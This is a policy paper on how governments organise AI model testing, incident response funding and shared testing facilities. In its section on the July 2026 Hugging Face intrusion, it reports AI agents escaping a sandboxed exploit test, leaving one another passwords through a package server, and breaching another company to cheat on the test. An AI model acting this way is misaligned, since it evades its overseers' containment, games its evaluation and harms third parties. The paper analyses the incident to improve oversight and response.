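A centre can write the evaluation harness that every test runs on, but only people who understand nuclear weapons can write a good nuclear test, and the correct answers may be classified. Moving those specialists to the centre would work only for a while, because they keep their knowledge current by working on weapons.

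It is less clear which agency should evaluate cybersecurity risks. Many of the best hackers work for private companies, and a civilian centre doesn't need secret data to check whether a model can find software flaws. But an intelligence agency knows more about the attacks foreign governments can already carry out, which helps it judge whether a model would give them new capabilities.

Interpreting test results takes knowledge of both AI evaluation and the subject being tested. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way. A centre can require every agency to examine the full record of an agent's steps, but it may take a biologist to notice which step in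 a laboratory procedure would normally stop an amateur.

The agencies also have to work quickly. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to outside partners. Suppose setting up access takes three days and four agencies then need ten days each. Testing one after another would take 43 days, which is too long. They could finish in 13 days by testing at the same time, but they would need enough computing power for four sets of tests at once and someone to schedule its use.

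Agencies with legal powers are responsible for acting on the results. The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a model, CISA can order civilian agencies to secure their systems, and each department chooses which AI systems it buys. Keeping these powers away from the testers lets them report a bad result without having to defend the action taken in response. But officials can ignore the results unless someone has a duty to consider them.

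### Britain, France and Japan

Britain has a central institute, UK AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal identity. It works with partners including the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. France created a federation, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), in January 2025. It links four existing bodies under the joint direction of the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, is closer to a secretariat that serves many ministries.

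| | UK AISI | INESIA | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of a ministry | Federation without a legal entity of its own | Office inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body |
| Members | One institute, with outside partners | The cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, the national testing laboratory and a digital regulation office | About ten ministries and agencies, plus public research institutes |
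| Staff | Its own | The members' staff | A few dozen at first |
| Source of money | The ministry's budget | The members' budgets | Mainly the host agency's public funding |
| Published output | Test results, research and free testing software | Contributions to joint tests with other countries | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |

The British arrangement has the strongest record of testing leading models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that UK AISI had more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, in mid-2026. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This isn't conclusive, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But the same companies gave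 both institutes access, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

UK AISI has no power to regulate developers. Transformer attributes the institute's influence partly to staff who also work, or used to work, elsewhere in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director. These ties help a civilian institute get secret information and access to ministers, but they are fragile because a new prime minister can choose another adviser.

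The French model is the easiest to start because nobody has to move staff or pass a law to create a new agency. It also keeps experts with colleagues in their own field. But each member has its own budget and urgent work. If the cybersecurity agency is dealing with a major attack, the federation can't easily make it test a model that week. A federation therefore needs firm promises of staff time, or a small common budget to buy it.

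Japan's secretariat suits a government that mainly wants its ministries to use the same methods. In September 2024, the secretariat published a guide to what an AI safety evaluation should cover and a guide to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A health ministry and a transport ministry can apply the same guide to very different products. Written guidance is useful for AI systems already on sale, but it can't show whether an unreleased model helps someone build a weapon. A secretariat needs its own laboratory, or a partner with one, to test for that.

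### The first American arrangement

The United States began with a central institute and strong partners. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for developers and told it to run voluntary, unclassified tests before release, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

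The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, was to lead tests for nuclear and radiological risks and coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

Every agency that tested an AI system, or paid for a test, had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, according to Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. The institute could therefore see all the results without controlling the tests for nuclear risks. A separate agreement let the Energy Department's national laboratories lend expertise and technical capacity to the institute. The Energy and Commerce departments also planned classified tests for chemical and biological risks,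 according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes their task as developing new tests and running joint risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

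TRAINS members pool expertise, equipment and other resources rather than money, which avoids most of the legal problems of moving funds between agencies. But the chair can't order another department to lend its scientists. Each member also keeps its own powers, so the taskforce can agree that a model is dangerous but has no power to act on it.

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), announced in March 2026, is narrower and clearer. GSA runs USAi, a secure platform that gives federal employees access to AI models. Under the agreement, GSA evaluates the models with software and advice on methods from CAISI, and tests them on real government work. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The arrangement combines GSA's knowledge of what federal employees need with CAISI's expertise in test design, so neither has to build the other's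 expertise. The announcement mentions no payment, which is fine for occasional advice, but CAISI will need funding if dozens of agencies ask for similar help.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave security agencies the leading role in one part of evaluation. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, put three bodies in charge of a new process for testing models' hacking abilities: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days to do two things:

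- Develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government early access.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order names officials for the director to consult, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST isn't among them, although the three lead bodies must consult it when they design the process. That role was added late. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft from May left out the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

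The security agencies have a reasonable claim to this work. The NSA knows what foreign hackers can do, and a public report on exactly how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The government would still need CAISI's agreements, or something like them, to test such a model before release.

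The order also assigns agencies joint work without shared funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear the resources and appropriate roles for developing the benchmarks. This gives each agency a reason to wait for another to pay. A simple improvement would be a written agreement that names who builds each test, whose computers run it and which budget covers the cost. The order's other joint project, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, is separate from the evaluation process.

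Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials disagreed about whether the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, though it kept testing models internally. Companies including OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power.

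At about the same time, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with a new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Unless another order preserves them, NNSA's formal lead on nuclear tests and the duty to share results within 30 days ended with the old memorandum. The new one directs the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the NSA to work with industry on securing advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. Its section on AI threats leaves out CAISI, according to the Hindustan Times. TRAINS may well continue, but it began as a way to carry out the old memorandum.

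The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it kept the document, the test measures and the starting date secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because UK AISI's work depends on early access to American models.

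### Who decided in practice

The first big decisions did not follow the order's procedure. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that these steps amount to licensing, which the order expressly says it does not authorize. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and critic of the president, nonetheless accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

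CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before the withdrawal, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome. It repeats Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the government's first response to Mythos, which includes the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and several White House aides but nobody from CAISI. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but in practice it was made by a shifting group around the president, and nobody had to explain how the test results affected the choice.

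On 4 October 2026 Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force coordinates federal work on AI and answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

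The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal response, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The force could settle the division of work, since it has the authority to bring the departments together. But its named leaders don't include the Commerce Secretary, whose department has the main civilian testing centre, or the Energy Secretary, whose department has the nuclear laboratories.

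The companies may also take over some of the testing. Shortly before the announcement, AI companies agreed in a voluntary pact with the White House to work with independent auditors, who would check whether the companies' systems behave as intended. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government evaluators unclear. A workable division would have auditors check ordinary reliability and company procedures while government testers concentrate on dangers that require secret knowledge to assess. Private auditors have no good way to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, and the government should not want them to have the knowledge needed to do so.

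### Where the testing centre belongs

The case for keeping the centre inside NIST is that NIST is good at measurement and standards and companies are used to working with it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports writing the centre into law but wants it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Of the centre's work, standards most need to come from a neutral body, because agencies and companies have to trust them. But if the centre worked only on standards, someone else would have to test unreleased models.

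The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) also keeps the centre inside NIST. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill in February. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI systems, using only information that is public or that developers provide voluntarily. It would give agencies resources to run their own evaluations and would meet with them twice a year. A related programme would test what AI systems can do, using the Energy Department's laboratories and resources from NIST and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The bill resembles the Japanese model for guidance and the French one for testing.

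Others want to move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do this and have the centre license private organizations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would be a large change for a body whose work with companies has been voluntary. Developers may be less willing to help the centre's scientists if the centre can also discipline their auditors, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs, even if they stay in the same office.

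H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would establish the centre in law within its current Commerce office and order a study of moving it to another Commerce office or to a stand-alone agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also considered the departments of Energy, Defense and State. They worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security secrets, the Defense Department has expertise in military uses, and the State Department handles diplomacy.

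But no department is free of such conflicts. In 2024 the Energy Department said that it and its laboratories aimed to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems, so it would be judging technology it also wants to develop. The Defense Department buys AI for warfare, and the NSA could use a model with strong hacking abilities for spying. Moving the centre would replace one conflict with another, and the centre might lose staff and have to spend months on new agreements.

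A national laboratory would offer more distance from day-to-day politics. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which outside organizations run for the government. The National Law Review says that such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and generally can't compete with private companies, so firms can trust them with sensitive information. But the centres may work for agencies other than their sponsor only under limited conditions, which is a drawback for a pooled fund. A laboratory is probably better suited to running classified tests than to coordinating the whole government.

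The Federation of American Scientists proposes combining these options. It would enlarge the centre, keep it in the Commerce Department and give it extra computing from the Energy Department's laboratories. The centre's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risk, and could send warnings directly to the National Security Council and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. This would address the main failure of 2026, when officials could make decisions about a model without properly weighing the centre's tests. A simpler version would require any official who wants to restrict a model to request the centre's assessment first and respond to it in writing.

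That duty seems more important than which department houses the centre. UK AISI has influence from inside an ordinary ministry, while CAISI had little even when its own department was making the decision. The best option is probably to keep the centre in the Commerce Department for now, give it a legal mandate, restore the rule that agencies share their results, and sign a standing agreement with the Energy Department for classified tests. If the growth mission still interferes with the centre's work, the study in H.R. 9363 could be used to argue for a stand-alone agency.

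Congress may take time to choose. Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will expire with the present Congress, and Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some future committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. A proposal to move the centre to another department could meet the same resistance, because it might also change which committees oversee the centre.

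## Shared incident response: roles, triggers and reserve funds

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, private companies handled almost all of the response. The United States has a reserve fund of nearly $100 million for serious cyber incidents, but budget records suggest most or all of it was still unspent in the autumn of 2025.

A pool for AI incidents would probably work best with two ways of releasing money. A duty officer could hand out small sums within hours, while most of the money would stay in reserve until a senior official declared an emergency.

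### How the models got in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a software flaw and turn it into a working attack. It had turned off some safeguards and ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the models off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company didn't plan to release, and less came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

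The agents had turned Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, into a message board where they left one another passwords and attack methods. On 8 July they escaped through it to the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, and they found working logins for the site that were publicly visible online. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into the company's production systems, and early on 13 July they copied private source code. About 44 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the theft of the code. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face; they did it to cheat on the test.

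OpenAI had at least three earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version, and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw. They let cyber tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

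### Who acted at each step

| Step | What happened | Who acted | Clear public role or budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings, May to 5 July | Staff investigated, repaired Artifactory and resumed testing | OpenAI | No |
| Detection, by 16 July | AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion | Hugging Face | No |
| Containment at the victim | Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | Hugging Face | No |
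| Notice, 16 July | The company told the public and law enforcement | Hugging Face | Partly: law enforcement received the report |
| Tracing the source, 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No |
| Shutdown at the source, 20 to 29 July | OpenAI stopped the test, then the research model | OpenAI | No |
| Recovery | Each company rebuilt its own systems and decided when to restart | Both companies | No |
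| Review, from late July | The companies and their outside advisers studied what went wrong | Both companies, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | No |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions no public body except law enforcement, and OpenAI's account of its response names none. Government agencies may have helped privately, but if they did, neither company seems to have thought the help important enough to describe.

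Tracing the source took longest. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned the source only because agents attacked its own systems two days later and set off an alarm. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

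If both companies had been sending technical evidence to a shared public team, an analyst there might have recognized the server address or matched the Artifactory break-in of 5 July to the attack a week later. This work needs a few people and a secure database, and it's hard for two companies to do when neither knows the other is involved.

To analyze the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance, but few hospitals or local governments will have the computers or staff to do so. A pool could keep one vetted model on secure servers for all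 its contributors, for little more than it would cost one of them to do so alone.

A government fund is poorly suited to stopping the agents, because it can't act fast enough. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that claim relies on hindsight. Whoever runs the agents must be able to shut them down without asking anyone's permission, and the public role is to check beforehand that they can.

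OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was over. It began disabling ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another copy from the same family. An outside inspector could have insisted on a full list of copies before anyone restarted related work, though the inspector might not have discovered the copy found on 29 July any sooner.

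Capable people carried out the review, but they had no public authority. OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its account of what the models did, and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were assessing the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report that Hugging Face published with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI still chose its advisers and decided when to publish its own findings. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those pressing the company to share more. The permanent investigation board that Egan and colleagues propose would provide the missing public authority if it could demand records.

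The police are an imperfect substitute because their usual task is to find a culprit, and Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. If an investigation ends because no human meant any harm, the public may never learn how to prevent similar incidents.

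The definition of a reportable incident can easily leave out the one lawmakers have in mind. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, they named the July intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, and to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion grew out of a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it wouldn't have had to report it.

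### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the day after the agents copied Hugging Face's code, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Executive Order 14409 had called for it within 30 days of 2 June. The Treasury leads the work with the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which acts through CISA. AI can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop companies and agencies from scanning for the same flaws and to get the most dangerous ones repaired first.

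The National Law Review describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. A company or agency submits a flaw that it found with AI.
2. Gold Eagle's software combines duplicate reports and helps officials decide which flaws are most urgent.
3. Officials send selected flaws to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
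4. The finder, the software's maker and the institute's coordinators use VINCE to agree on a repair and on when to publish the flaw.
5. The maker releases the repair, and users have to install it.

The law firm Steptoe gives the opposite order, with reports entering through VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle. Both routes may exist. In guidance quoted in an article on the legal site Mondaq, CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional reports and says Gold Eagle helps it sort what arrives there. The Record reports that the institute also helped build the intake platform.

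Very little information about the project's funding is public. The executive order relies on existing appropriations, and the announcements give no separate budget. The arrangement is also legally awkward because the Treasury leads a project that depends on a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department. The National Law Review says how the Treasury assigns work to the centre could affect how the project operates. The obvious solution would be a reimbursable agreement under which the Treasury pays the Defense Department for a set amount of work.

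The clearinghouse's results are also unclear. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank flaws, but it gave no count of repairs. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that most of the limited public information still came from the executive order. The number of reports received would be a poor measure of success, because NIST's vulnerability database already receives more reports than its analysts can process. A faster way to submit them could lengthen the queue. It would be more useful to publish how many serious flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair and how long each repair took.

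Gold Eagle doesn't respond to incidents. Companies must report an active attack through existing channels. Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and legal protections for companies that share information were due to expire at the end of September 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the clearinghouse could have warned other Artifactory users about the flaws the agents found, but it couldn't have stopped the agents, replaced stolen credentials or paid for Hugging Face's clean-up. California's AI Cyber Defense Program, which Governor Gavin Newsom announced in August, is broader because it is meant to support incident response as well as the search for flaws.

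### How a reserve fund works

Money for a response usually comes from a budget that an agency has already planned to spend on something else. A reserve fund avoids this by setting money aside before anyone knows what the emergency will be. The US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created in November 2021, shows the five stages:

- **Deposit.** Congress put in $20 million a year for fiscal 2022 to 2026. Each deposit remains available until the end of fiscal 2028.
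- **Trigger.** The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the National Cyber Director and declare a significant incident.
- **Release.** CISA can then spend the money on help such as malware analysis, searches for intruders, contract staff and replacement equipment. The help can go to federal, state, local and tribal governments or to private companies.
- **Accounting.** The secretary must notify Congress immediately, publish the declaration within 72 hours and report on the spending within 180 days. Recipients must report how they used the money.
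- **Refill.** Congress can appropriate more, and federal agencies can repay the fund for some kinds of help if Congress has approved money for that purpose.

The U.S. Code's *Declaration* sets two conditions for the trigger. A specific significant incident must have happened or be likely to happen imminently, and other resources must be likely to prove inadequate. An incident is significant if it causes, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, public confidence or public health. The secretary can't delegate the decision. A declaration ends within 120 days unless the secretary renews it.

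Several features would suit AI incidents. The secretary can act before the harm occurs and doesn't need to know who caused it, so a declaration could have come before 20 July, when OpenAI realized its models were responsible. The published declaration can't name an affected company, which removes one reason for a victim to resist it. Before any declaration, CISA may also use the fund to sign standby contracts with private incident responders.

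The July intrusion would probably have failed the second part of the trigger. Hugging Face hired its own forensic specialists and contained the attack, so it would have been hard to show that other resources were insufficient. A school district with the same problem might have a stronger case on that point but struggle to show harm on a national scale. Together, the two conditions exclude many victims who need help.

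The fund also covers only incidents that threaten information or computer systems. If a model helped somebody make a biological weapon without breaking into any computer systems, the fund wouldn't apply. An AI reserve would need a wider definition of an incident and a rule for deciding when another emergency fund should pay instead.

The rules on refilling are weak too. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund* lets CISA help a private company on condition that the company repays the cost, but the only deposits it lists are appropriations and repayments from federal agencies. A company's repayment would therefore presumably go to the Treasury, leaving the fund smaller until Congress appropriated more money.

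### What the fund has spent

The White House's budget office, OMB, must approve how agencies use their appropriations, and the public website OpenOMB collects the approvals. Of each $20 million deposit, $50,000 goes to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, leaving $19.95 million. On 30 September 2025, OMB estimated that the whole $19.95 million from 2022 would carry over into the new fiscal year, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025). OpenOMB shows the same balance for the 2023 and 2024 deposits.

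CISA had therefore spent none of the first three deposits, which total $59.85 million. These balances don't show whether it used the fourth (2025) deposit, but it would be odd to spend that one and leave three older ones untouched. If it spent nothing from the fourth, the fifth deposit brought the fund to $99.75 million at the start of fiscal 2026.

Most likely, no secretary had made a declaration by the end of September 2025. The balances don't prove this, because a declaration permits spending without requiring it. But a secretary must first find that other resources are probably insufficient, and would have little reason to do so and then not spend the reserve. The balances also can't rule out a declaration or spending in fiscal 2026, the year of the Hugging Face intrusion.

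The country had serious incidents in those years. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. Later that year, officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several large telephone companies. Other budgets may have covered the government's part of the response, in which case the trigger worked as Congress intended. Even so, a fund that goes unspent through both events is more like insurance against a national catastrophe than a working budget for incident response.

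The untouched balances also mean that CISA hadn't used the first three deposits for standby contracts, which need no declaration. OMB may have contributed to the slow start in November 2022, when it barred CISA from committing the 2023 deposit until five business days after the department submitted a final plan for running the fund (OpenOMB, *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, 2022). The September 2025 approvals no longer contain that condition, so it doesn't explain why the money was still there three years later.

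An AI reserve should have a separate budget for preparation, with its own yearly target. For instance, a $100 million fund could spend 5 per cent, or $5 million, a year on retainers, drills and security clearances. Contributors would benefit even in a year without an emergency, and the money would reach responders faster when one came.

### Two health emergency funds

International health agencies have tried both a strict trigger and a loose one. The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, when large sums arrived months too late. In mid-2017 it arranged $425 million of insurance through $320 million in bonds and $105 million in swaps, contracts that spread the same risk. Investors received high interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

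Investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, so the facility relied on published counts of cases and deaths. For a coronavirus, it could pay out no sooner than 12 weeks after the outbreak began. It also required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country, and a case count that was still growing.

The rules for Ebola also required deaths in more than one country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because the virus barely spread across the border. The facility sent the country about $61 million for Ebola through a separate cash account with looser rules.

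COVID-19 met the conditions on 31 March 2020, and the outside firm that checked the figures confirmed this in mid-April. That was 11 weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, and the world already had about two million confirmed cases. The insurance paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 poor countries, an average of about $3 million each. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired that July.

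Unlike the World Bank's insurance, WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies can release money without waiting for a set number of deaths. Member states created the fund in May 2015 with a target of $100 million. WHO can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours and add more later. By early February 2020 it had released about $9 million for COVID-19. The World Bank's insurance paid about 22 times as much, but roughly ten weeks later.

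If released quickly, $500,000 can pay for a team to investigate an outbreak while it is still small, but it can't cover a long campaign. A fund that approves requests easily also needs regular refilling. WHO's fund depends on voluntary contributions and has generally held much less than its target. If several emergencies come close together, the early ones can use up money needed for a later, worse one.

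The World Bank's trigger and the American one are strict for different reasons. The World Bank's formula let investors predict exactly when it would have to pay, but couldn't respond to a danger that didn't fit the formula. The American secretary can use judgement, but has to publicly find that the government's ordinary resources are inadequate, and may prefer not to. An AI incident would expose both weaknesses, because there are no standard counts of AI harm to base a formula on, and officials may be reluctant to declare an emergency over a technology they don't yet understand.

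### Setting the trigger

The trigger should depend on the amount. Let *p* be the chance that an incident will turn out to be serious, *L* the extra harm if the pool waits to be sure, and *c* the money wasted if it pays for a minor incident. Paying early is worthwhile if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*). For a given *L*, a larger *c* therefore requires a higher *p*.

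Suppose sending a forensic team costs $500,000, and waiting would add $10 million to the damage from a serious incident. The pool should send the team if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the incident is serious. If a recovery across several agencies costs $20 million, and waiting would add $40 million to the damage, the pool should wait until the chance is at least one in three. These figures are invented, but in general the pool needs much weaker evidence to make a small payment than a large one, unless waiting is almost harmless.

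The calculation leaves out the value of having money for the next emergency. Wasting a dollar may do much more harm when the fund is nearly empty than when it is full, because the pool could have to turn away a hospital a month later. The trigger should therefore become stricter as the balance falls, or the pool should ring-fence part of its money.

For a $100 million AI reserve, the rules could look like this:

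| | First response | Major response | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who releases the money | Duty officer | Head of the lead agency | Cabinet secretary |
| Evidence needed | A credible report of harm, or of an agent breaching its limits | Confirmed harm that the victim can't handle alone | Harm, or imminent harm, across several organizations |
| Limit per incident | $500,000 | $5 million | Whatever remains |
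| Yearly limit | $10 million | $30 million | None |
| Time to decide | 24 hours | Three days | Three days |

The yearly limits keep at least $60 million for emergencies, even in a year with 20 first responses and six major ones. The permanent shared teams would handle everyday incidents, leaving most of the reserve for a flaw that affects everyone.

A credible report should be enough to trigger a first response, because proof takes too long. If OpenAI had reported the Artifactory break-in of 5 July, it would have qualified under these rules three days before the agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would also have qualified, even though nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible.

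Deadlines matter as much as evidence. If an official doesn't answer a request for a major response within three days, the pool could release the first $1 million automatically and require the official to explain any refusal to release the rest. Officials would still use their judgement, which the World Bank's formula didn't allow, but they would find it harder to avoid a decision by doing nothing. Busy officials might let weak requests through, so the automatic payment should stay small.

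The pool also needs a way to recover money from a developer whose system caused the harm. Otherwise contributors would be insuring AI companies for free, and the companies would have less reason to prevent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was known to be responsible four days after Hugging Face announced the incident, so a pool that had paid for Hugging Face's forensic work could have billed OpenAI almost at once. But a developer that expects a bill may keep quiet about a near-miss. To encourage reporting, the pool could charge the full cost to a company that waits for its victim to find out and a reduced amount to one that reports within a day.

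## Who controls the shared facility

Agencies that have agreed how to divide the costs and work of a shared laboratory can still disagree about priority for using it. Contributors need to settle the rules before the laboratory opens, when they are easiest to write because nobody knows which agency they will hurt. The rules need to cover whose request comes first, who may see a company's model and the test results, what the public can read, who appoints the head, who audits the work and how a contributor can leave.

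An agreement among the contributors can cover most of this, but it helps little when the White House wants a different director or fewer published reports. The American testing centre faced both situations in 2026.

### Whose model goes first

If three models arrive on the same day at a laboratory with two test teams, and each team needs three weeks to test a model, the third model has to wait until day 21. If the government may keep each model for only 30 days, the third gets just nine of the 21 days of testing it needs.

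Three agencies have asked for the tests, and the laboratory's staff have made a rough guess at the danger of each model:

- The benefits department pays 60 per cent of the budget and asked first. Its model, A, has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous.
- The energy department pays 10 per cent and asked second. Model B has a 20 per cent chance.
- The cybersecurity agency pays 30 per cent and asked last. Model C has a 10 per cent chance.

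| Rule | Finished on day 21 | Finished on day 42 | Chance that the late model is dangerous | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A and B | C | 10% | Asking early |
| Ranking by risk | B and C | A | 2% | A good case that the model is dangerous |
| Ranking by contribution | A and C | B | 20% | Paying more |

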